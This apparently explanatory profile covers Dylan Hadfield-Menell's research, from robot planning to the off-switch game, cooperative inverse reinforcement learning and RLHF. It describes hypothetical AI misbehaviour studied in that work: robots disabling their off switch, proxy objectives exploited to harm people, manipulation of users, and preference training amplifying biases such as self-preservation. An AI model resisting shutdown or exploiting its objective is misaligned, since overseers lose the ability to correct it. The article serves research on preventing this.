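# Dylan Hadfield-Menell: career and research in AI alignment

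## Who is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and how did he come to AI alignment?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with the goals and values of the people it serves. On his MIT page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he counts society as a whole, as well as a system's users, among those whose values matter. He is an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). A 2026 Boston University profile, also titled *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, lists him as an associate professor too.

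Hadfield-Menell came to AI alignment from robotics. He first researched how robots could plan long tasks efficiently, then moved towards alignment around 2016, partway through a doctorate at UC Berkeley. The two subjects are related. A planning program works out how to reach a given goal, while alignment research starts from the worry that the goal itself may be wrong.

### The problem he works on

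Hadfield-Menell borrows some of his terms from economics, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a chief executive does for shareholders. In his work, the agent is an AI system and the principal is the person or group it serves. Designers commonly give such a system a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and let it find behaviour that scores well. The rule almost never captures everything the principal wants, so the system pursues a proxy objective, a stand-in for its designer's full goal.

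His stock example, which he gives in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, is a robot vacuum whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible. Suppose the floor holds 50 grams of dirt and the robot earns one point per gram. It earns 50 points if it cleans the floor once, and 500 if it cleans the floor ten times, dumping the dirt back out between cleanings. The points reward a proxy, dirt collected, instead of the clean floor the householder wanted, so the better the robot is at collecting points, the worse off the householder is. Hadfield-Menell usually defines safety against a modest baseline, which is that a badly specified goal should leave people no worse off than having no robot.

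In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell distinguishes failures caused by a badly chosen objective from ordinary malfunctions. When a car's autopilot crashes because it misreads the road, better computer vision helps. When a recommendation system promotes addictive or extremist posts because its designers told it to maximise engagement, it is doing its job well, and a more capable system would probably do more damage. He argues that this is because people use capable systems where more is at stake, and because such systems are better at exploiting any gap between the stated objective and the intended one. The system does this without malice, since it has no information about the intended goal and so cannot detect the gap. He also grants that a better way of writing objectives would not settle who should choose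 them, or make companies adopt them.

### Planning for robots at MIT

Hadfield-Menell earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT and stayed for a Master of Engineering (M.Eng.), which he completed in 2013. Leslie Pack Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, roboticists at CSAIL, supervised his thesis, in which he tried to fix a weakness in one of their planning methods.

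Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez designed their method to handle long household jobs. In *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, they tested it in a simulated kitchen on problems that took about 100 pick or place operations. Searching for a plan of that length all at once is impractical. With ten options at every step, there are a trillion possible twelve-step plans, but four separate three-step plans involve only 4,000 possible sequences in total.

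In *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez cut the long problem into short ones. The planner first makes a coarse plan, leaving for later how each step will become possible. It commits to that plan, makes a finer plan for the first step alone, and repeats this until it reaches a movement the robot can perform. After the robot moves, the planner plans the next piece from wherever things have ended up, which is what "in the now" refers to. In their worked example, a robot has to wash an object and put it in a storage room. The coarse plan has two steps, wash and store. The planner doesn't need to predict where in the washer the object will come to rest, because the object is already there when it plans the storing step.

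Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledged that they gave up any guarantee of a good plan in return for speed. The effort a coarse step takes depends on details the planner hasn't filled in yet, so it has no sound basis for comparing coarse plans. In the washing example, two objects block the robot's way, and the planner picks one to move first without estimating which order takes less effort. It also solves each short problem separately, so the robot may repeat work that two steps could have shared.

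An invented delivery problem shows the waste. A van at a depot has to take two parcels to neighbouring houses 20 minutes away. The coarse plan is to deliver parcel one, then parcel two. The planner refines the first step into loading parcel one, driving out and dropping it off. It then refines the second into driving back, loading parcel two, driving out again and dropping it off. Each short plan is sensible on its own, but the van spends 60 minutes on the road, when loading both parcels at the start would have cut that to 20.

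In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell (2013) analysed where such inefficiencies come from and argued that the standard optimisation techniques for single-layer planning were unlikely to fix them. He instead proposed an algorithm called RCHPN, which improves the plan while the robot is carrying it out. It relies on peephole optimisation, an idea from compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. A compiler can look at a few neighbouring instructions at a time and swap in a more efficient equivalent without reconsidering the whole program.

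For the van, a repair of this kind would go roughly as follows:

1. Before the van leaves, the program looks at the step it is about to refine together with the one after it.
2. It estimates what each will need. Both need the van, at the depot, with room for a parcel.
3. If the van has room for two parcels, it plans the two deliveries as a single problem, and the van makes one trip. If there is room for only one, merging gains nothing and the original plan stands.

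Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Hadfield-Menell framed the whole question as estimating what resources an abstract step will need before its details are filled in, and he proposed a general way to do this. The search stays small because it covers only a few neighbouring steps at once.

To test the algorithm, he made up a planning problem called marsupial logistics. In robotics, a marsupial team has carrier robots that transport and deploy smaller passenger robots, as *A Motion Planning Approach for Marsupial Robotic Systems* explains, and logistics problems involve moving goods from place to place. The name suggests a combination of the two, which would be hard for a planner that treats each errand separately, since many errands share a carrier's time and space. On large instances, RCHPN cut execution cost by up to 30% compared with a standard hierarchical planner. That is much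 less than the saving in the van example, but RCHPN kept the short searches that made the original method usable. Hadfield-Menell, Lozano-Perez and Kaelbling reported the same figure in *Optimization in the now*, at the IEEE robotics and automation conference (ICRA) in May 2013.

### Berkeley and the turn to alignment

Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013 and at first continued working on task and motion planning, which involves choosing both a robot's sequence of steps and the physical movements that carry them out. *Guided search for task and motion plans using learned heuristics* (Chitnis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches for a plan using rules of thumb it has learned instead of ones an engineer wrote.

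Hadfield-Menell, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential quadratic programming for task plan optimization*, went after a problem much like the one in his master's thesis. Take a plan to fetch a can: move to the can, pick it up, move with it, put it down. The plan leaves open where the robot should stand to grasp the can and what path it should follow. The usual approach picks a standing position, fixes it, and then plans each leg of the journey separately. A poor first pick forces a long detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated every open choice in the plan as one optimisation problem. Writing τₜ for the robot's position at time t, the basic version is to

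minimise Σₜ ‖τₜ − τₜ₊₁‖²

subject to three constraints: the robot must be able to get from each position to the next, it must keep a safe distance from obstacles, and it must start and finish in the right places. The sum penalises long jumps between successive positions, so a low total means a short, smooth path. The exact problem is too irregular to solve directly. The algorithm therefore replaces it with a simpler approximation that holds near the current guess, solves that, moves a limited distance towards the answer, and repeats.

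In a simulated room full of movable obstacles, joint optimisation found paths with a quarter to half the cost of those from the usual approach, but took 1.5 to 3 times as long to compute them. Whether the better paths are worth the extra computing time depends on how valuable the robot's time is compared with the computer's.

By the time the group presented this paper in October 2016, his interests were already shifting. Berkeley had launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) on 29 August under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of the standard AI textbook. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the centre's focus as value alignment, which means training AI systems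 to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on initial programming alone, as older methods did.

Hadfield-Menell could join CHAI without changing laboratories. Russell was one of his three advisers, and TerraSwarm (2016), a research programme that funded Pieter Abbeel, listed the other two, Abbeel and Anca Dragan, among the new centre's co-principal investigators. He had no part in running CHAI, but as one of its doctoral students he did some of its earliest research. CHAI's *Our People* describes his work at Berkeley as having "taken a turn" towards AI safety and, in the longer term, value alignment. It highlights two papers he wrote with his advisers: one from 2016 on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model of a robot learning what a person wants by working with them, and one from 2017 on when a robot would let a person switch it off. According to his colleagues'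 entries on the page, Jaime Fernández Fisac, a fellow doctoral student, worked with him on solving the cooperative learning model, and Steven Wang, then an intern, worked with him on extending a related method for interpreting reward functions.

His dissertation suggests how the planning work led to alignment. Writing out a robot's behaviour by hand is too hard, so AI researchers learned to specify a goal and let a general-purpose algorithm find the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell compares such algorithms to compilers, with the goal as the source code. RCHPN and the trajectory optimiser both take this approach, and both treat the cost function as given. Once the algorithms work, most of what can still go wrong lies in the goal, just as a perfect compiler will faithfully translate a program that contains a mistake. In Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), a podcast interview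 from the months between Berkeley and MIT, he described his research as the study of the channels through which people tell a system what they want. He said, in effect, that there is no external standard for how a system ought to behave, as there is for the pixels in a photograph, so one has to ask the people who built it what they intended.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation is dated summer 2021. Russell and Dragan co-chaired the committee, and Abbeel and the roboticist Ken Goldberg also served on it. In the acknowledgements, Hadfield-Menell thanks Russell, Dragan and Abbeel as his advisers. CHAI's page lists him as a doctoral student from 2013 to 2020, so he seems to have finished most of the work some months before he received the degree. CHAI (2021) reported that he had published the thesis in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, apparently misreading its title.

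During these years he interned at Facebook and Microsoft and was technical lead on *The Future Starts Here*, an exhibition at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London.

### Return to MIT

Hadfield-Menell had accepted a post at MIT by July 2020, when CHAI (2020) announced that he would start a year later. He joined EECS as an assistant professor in 2021. His new group was named after alignment and worked mostly on it, but he also continued to work on planning. In *Guided Imitation of Task and Motion Planning*, McDonald and Hadfield-Menell (2021) trained a neural network to imitate a planner, and used the partly trained network to speed up the planner by a factor of up to 2.6.

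Hadfield-Menell became an associate professor without tenure on 1 July 2025, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*. At MIT, this rank falls between assistant professor and a tenured post. He has taught introductory programming, robotics, a seminar on AI alignment and, most recently, "AI: Decision-Making and Society". He wrote a new ethics module for the robotics course. From 2020 to 2024 he also held a post at Preamble AI, a company that sells AI safety services.

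The Berkeley Fellowship and a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation helped pay for his doctorate. He also won Berkeley's C.V. Ramamoorthy Distinguished Research Award. As an assistant professor at MIT, he held the Bonnie and Marty (1964) Tenenbaum career development chair, which supports junior faculty.

In 2022 he became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow, through a programme that funds research on a list of hard problems in AI, including alignment. Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* describes his project as building systems that can manage uncertainty about their rewards and adjust the range of goals they consider possible as their influence over the world grows. Part of the work uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to model situations in which an AI system could manipulate the people it deals with. He expects systems to manipulate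 people by default wherever doing so raises their score and the objective doesn't penalise it.

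## What did his doctoral work show about machines that are unsure of their goals?

Hadfield-Menell built his 2021 dissertation around three claims. The first is that an incomplete objective puts a machine in conflict with the person it serves. The second is that a machine can avoid much of the damage if it treats its objective as uncertain and learns from what the person does. The third is that people act differently when a machine is learning from them, so a good assistant has to account for this strategic behavior. Most of the supporting results came from earlier papers he wrote with his advisers and fellow students, and other researchers have found gaps in several of those results.

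### Incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete objective does real harm. In their model, a person values L features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person can't write all L features into the robot's objective, so they give it a proxy that counts only some of them. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, in any way that raises the proxy, until it can go no higher.

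Suppose the person values two things, in amounts a and b, and the total value is ln a + ln b. The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. Resources limit a + b to 10, and the proxy counts only a. Starting from one unit of each, the robot first uses up the spare resources and then starts taking from b:

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
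| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy improves at every step. The true value also improves while there are spare resources, but then it collapses, falling without limit as b approaches zero. The best split, five of each, is worth 3.22, but nothing in the proxy indicates that this split is best.

The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. First, for every level u, the set of physically possible states of the world worth at least u to the person must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, some feature missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, a robot optimizing any fixed proxy that omits even one feature eventually drives the true value below u, whatever algorithm it uses.

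Two changes to the example show why both conditions matter. If the value were a + b, the robot could shift resources from b to a forever and the total would stay at 10. If a law stopped b from falling below 1, the robot would stop at (9, 1), and the person would be better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but whose proxy covers only two of these. Whichever two they pick, the system eventually leaves the designers worse off than before. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell suggests that optimisation often works well in the short term partly because people write objectives that suit the world as it is, and problems arise once the world has changed enough. The theorem doesn't establish how long the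 good period will last. It also assumes that the robot pursues the proxy to its limit and that nobody steps in.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the unmentioned features alone. In the example, b would stay at 1 and the robot would stop at (9, 1). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard in practice, because the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

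The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At (9, 1) an extra unit of b is worth far more than an extra unit of a, so the person tells the robot to pursue b until the two are level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such revisions bring steady improvement if three things are true:

- the robot doesn't waste the resources it takes from other features;
- it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks;
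- each new proxy counts the features that matter most at that moment.

If the robot can waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the person should switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, at least in the model. This is demanding for the person, who has to know at every check which features matter most at that point.

Economists have long studied a similar problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts that don't cover every eventuality. The dissertation borrows an example from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, in which paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured goal out of an AI system's objective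 because other important goals can't be measured. People who sign contracts also have courts and social norms to fill in what they left out, which a robot with a fixed reward function lacks.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

People can revise a robot's objective only if the robot lets them. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason not to, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the conditions under which a robot would not disable its off switch. The game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the model behind the dissertation's third claim.

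The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- **Act at once**, bypassing the person. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. A rational person allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

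Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action when U is −10.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. The robot then does better by deferring only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain U is +10 gains nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to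 preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The paper itself uses a more forgiving model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the interruptions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and this model of error typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and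 finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

The formula also shows a weakness, because σ² falls as the robot learns more about what the person wants, and its incentive to defer falls too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in the game, where the robot can learn only from the person's decision. If it could learn from another source, its best plan might be to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide whether to act. Keeping the robot permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem either. In their simulations, a robot deferred more but achieved less when it was less certain than its evidence justified, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

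The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the person can't see everything that matters. Suppose a robot has checked that an action is worth +10, while the person can't see the check and knows only that proposals of this kind lose 2 on average. Given what they know, the person rationally switches the robot off. Deferring therefore earns 0 and bypassing the person earns 10, unless the robot can pass on what it has seen. This seems to me the most serious objection to the game, since people will often know less than a capable system about what it is proposing.

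The off-switch game leaves open where the right amount of uncertainty should come from. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot gets it by treating the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this method assumes designers tend to pick a reward function that produces good behaviour in the environment where they develop it. The reward function is therefore a poor guide to anything that environment lacked. In the main experiment, the designer forgets to penalise lava, and the robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava and otherwise dirt and grass. A robot that takes the reward function literally may go straight across the lava. The inverse-reward-design robot considers many possible true reward functions, including some that penalise lava heavily, and plans cautiously, so it goes round. The same caution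 would also keep it away from harmless new things.

Hadfield-Menell used this method to revise proxies in practice. Designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot combines these into one estimate of what the designers want. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports that this was less work for designers and led to better performance overall.

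Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that these results depend on the robot being uncertain in the right way. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot rates the risky action higher whatever θ is, and no instruction changes its choice. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1, and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the 2 the person can gain at most. An off switch doesn't help, because obeying it is a mistake according to the faulty formula.

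Carey noted that a wrong prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs about θ, can cause the same problem. Forcing the robot to shut down on command raises the person's average result to 0.9, but this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the command works. Carey therefore argued for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the rest of the program is wrong. Carey thought such a module could probably fit within the CIRL framework, so the objection was to relying on uncertainty instead of a working off switch.

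Hadfield-Menell partly agrees in his dissertation. He describes a coffee robot that takes orders each morning and learns to correct its sleepy owner's mistakes. The owner sometimes picks a low-calorie drink to stay within a weekly budget. The robot's model leaves out that budget, so the robot takes these choices for mistakes and starts overriding them. In simulations of similar order-following robots, one whose model lacked relevant features was still wrongly overriding people after 100 rounds, while one that tracked irrelevant features learned more slowly but had recovered by then. He concludes that designers should err towards including too many features in a robot's model. He also proved that a robot which acts on the single best-fitting estimate of someone's preferences will make the same choices even if it misjudges how error-prone that person is. Neither result deals with Carey's sign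 error, because the robot in that case treats the faulty formula as certain.

### Teaching the robot

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. It usually treats the person as an expert who simply does a task while the robot watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would also explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

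CIRL is a game between a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world, s, and each other's actions, aᴴ and aᴿ. They receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ; the robot starts with a probability distribution over it. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so no one has to program teaching or learning as a goal. Hadfield-Menell calls the wider family of models assistance games. CIRL is the basic case, with one person who has fixed preferences and knows what they are.

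The paper uses a small example about office supplies to show the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

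Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a larger test on a simulated grid where some areas carried more reward than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot started from a random position and acted on the preferences it had inferred. In the illustrated example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both high-reward areas. They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features. Robots that saw the teaching demonstrations lost less reward and inferred the preferences more accurately, and the differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001 on all three measures). However, no real people took part, and the program that produced the teaching demonstrations was built around the robot's learning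 method, an advantage an ordinary user wouldn't have.

Finding the best joint strategy also takes a lot of computation. The original paper reduced the problem to a standard kind of planning under uncertainty, but the number of options grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed that exponential factor with a method that Hadfield-Menell helped to develop. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. But according to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, it is still too slow for a robot to use while working.

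Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve quickly, and their example also shows how ordinary inference can keep a person from getting what they want. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, either an L or another shape. At a certain point, someone who wants the L can place the next block on top or at the side equally well, but someone who wants the other shape has to place it at the side. Suppose the robot initially gives the other shape probability b. After it sees a block placed at the side, ordinary inference raises this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b starts at 0.25, it rises to at most 0.4, so the robot still treats the L as more likely and finishes it, and a person who wants the other shape has no move that would prevent this.

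In their paper, the robot resolves this by assuming that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would then place the block on top to avoid confusion, so if the block is at the side, the person must want the other shape. In games where every goal has a move that distinguishes it from the others, one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best possible joint strategy.

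This depends heavily on the person behaving that way. Someone who wants the L and doesn't think about the robot might well put the block at the side, and the robot would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot, even with an inaccurate model of the person, responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

Hadfield-Menell had examined the same risk in his dissertation, with mixed results. In a simulated kitchen, a robot that expected its user to teach still did well when the user simply cooked. Teaching there mostly meant choosing between equally good moves, so the two looked much alike. The results were far worse in a game based on slot machines, where the person's choices affect the outcome only by informing the robot. The person might name the same machine again after a win and a different one after a loss, which lets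 the robot work out every payout. But the opposite pattern is just as informative, and a robot that expects the wrong one can end up with the lowest possible winnings. Hadfield-Menell left open how to design assistants that benefit from teaching but remain reliable without it. He suggested that this may be easier where people's actions at least sometimes affect the outcome directly.

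## What has his Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT found?

The robots in Hadfield-Menell's doctoral work had goals that somebody could write down, even when the robot was unsure which goal was right. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, don't come with such a goal. Developers shape their behaviour after the main training, largely by showing them which answers people prefer. Much of the Algorithmic Alignment Group's research is about how well this works and how long the effects last.

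### The group and its researchers

The Algorithmic Alignment Group is part of CSAIL's Embodied Intelligence Group. Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group's list of papers starts in 2022. Its home page gives no founding date.

That list has 31 papers for 2022 to 2025. Hadfield-Menell is last author of most, which in computer science usually means that he supervised the work, and first author of none. Stephen Casper is an author of 20 and first author of 13. Casper worked at CHAI and in a Harvard laboratory before his doctorate, and the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper* describes his main interest as finding and fixing flaws in neural networks as automatically as possible. He recently became an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. A University of Maryland talk notice that mentions upcoming events in 2026 still lists him as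 in his final semester at MIT. Other first authors include Stewart Slocum, who worked on human feedback, and Rachel Ma, a doctoral student since 2023 who works on assistance.

The group has shifted its focus toward language models. Its 2022 papers deal with image-recognition networks, recommendation systems and agents that learn in simulated games, and no title from that year mentions language models. Language models appear in 2023 and soon dominate the technical papers. The group's descriptions of itself have changed too. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, written when Hadfield-Menell was an assistant professor, emphasizes groups of AI systems and pairs such as a human and a robot. He now lists the internals of modern AI systems first, then learning from human feedback, and multi-agent and societal oversight last.

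### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate or choose as better. People compare pairs of answers and pick one from each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. It assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

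Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its original behavior. The learned score is a proxy objective, so the worries in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation apply to it.

In 2023 Casper and 31 co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell as last author, published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper distinguishes faults that better technique might fix from faults inherent in the method. Two later papers address one kind each.

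*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) addresses an apparently fixable problem, which is that models trained on preferences give much less varied answers than the people who trained them would. For instance, when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, one such model kept using the same name and the same family relationship.

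Slocum and colleagues traced this to the penalty. Suppose a share p of raters prefer y to y′. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If β is the weight on the penalty and π₀ is the starting model, the trained model π does best by giving the two answers in the ratio

π(y)/π(y′) = [π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' odds to the 10th power or higher. If 80% of raters prefer y, a β of 0.1 turns their 4-to-1 odds into 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the minority's answer almost never appears. At the same β, a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12.

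The penalty both discourages answers to which the starting model gave low probability and encourages variety. Slocum and colleagues separated these effects in a method they call Soft Preference Learning, which uses β to weight the first and a separate parameter, α, to weight the second. The exponent on the raters' odds is then 1/α. The table shows how this changes the 80–20 split when β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability.

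| α | Odds for the majority's answer | Its share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

For the experiments on general chat, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B-Instruct on a standard set of human preferences. They compared their method with the usual fix of raising the "temperature", which makes each successive word more random. At a temperature of 1.4, the ordinary model's stories became more varied but filled up with non-words. Soft Preference Learning produced a similar gain in variety with much less damage, because it adjusts the probabilities of whole answers without changing their ranking. In other tests, models trained with it solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed several attempts, and their confidence on multiple-choice questions matched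 their accuracy better. The mathematics result makes sense because, if most preferred solutions use one technique, a model that always uses it will repeatedly fail on problems that need another.

The case for fair representation is weaker. Slocum and colleagues proved that α = 1 reproduces the raters' split, but in practice quality dropped as α rose, and intermediate values gave the best results. Their example stories used an α twice as large as β. If β were 0.1, α would be 0.2, as in the second row of the table, where the minority still gets about one answer in a thousand. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason quality drops. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference set they used, and much of that disagreement is probably error. A model that copies the split also copies the errors, and vote counts don't show whether a minority is mistaken or has different values.

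It is also hard to check whether a trained model represents anyone's views. One approach is to give it surveys written for people and compare its answers with those of people from a particular country or culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) concludes that evaluations of cultural alignment in language models are unreliable. A good survey score is therefore poor evidence that a method like Slocum's has represented minority views fairly.

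The other fault is more fundamental to the method. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied what happens when a model's good answers share an unwanted habit. Hahm, who led the work, and Lee are at KAIST, a South Korean university. People compare answers the model wrote, and their choices record which answer they preferred but not why. If the better answers also tend to promote a brand, training can reward the promotion along with the quality.

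To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small model to mention "AI" more often in its good answers than in its poor ones. They had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, then built a preference set by pairing the best answer with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. After training on these pairs with either of two standard methods, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from about 19% to 100%.

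When two answers were otherwise similar, the ranking model ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. Human raters also favored answers without it, by 36.05% to 1.31%. Hahm and colleagues repeated a version of the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine grew.

In that version, the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This setup shows why a better reward model may not help. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and biased, and the other half are poor and unbiased. A judge who picks the best of four will pick a biased answer 15 times out of 16, even if the judge ignores bias. Hahm and colleagues found that bias grew in this way when they used outside reward models that were not biased themselves. The bias stopped growing when they made biased and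 unbiased answers equally good.

The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF won't remove such a link once it exists. The researchers built the link in, so the experiment doesn't establish how often one arises by accident. They propose a way to detect the pattern, but the existing remedies they tried either left some of the bias or made the answers worse.

### Looking inside models

Human raters see only a model's answers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model to produce its outputs, might reveal problems that don't show in those answers. But an interpretability tool can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, and usually nobody knows the correct one to compare it with.

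Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), with Hadfield-Menell as last author. They planted known faults in image-recognition networks and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. For example, a network might recognise animals correctly except that it labels any picture containing a fork as a cat. A feature synthesis tool generates images that strongly activate some part of the network. The tool passes only if people can see forks in the images it makes for "cat" and name the fault, however plausible the images look to an expert.

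This lets researchers score interpretability tools, and in 2024 Casper and others reported on a public competition for interpreting image networks. The test is limited because somebody has already thought of the planted faults, and they may be simpler or more self-contained than the faults a network picks up in ordinary training. Finding them is therefore a minimum requirement for a tool meant to find unknown faults. The method grew out of 2022 work by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, who looked for faults by pasting pieces of one image into another. That work won a best paper award at a machine learning safety workshop.

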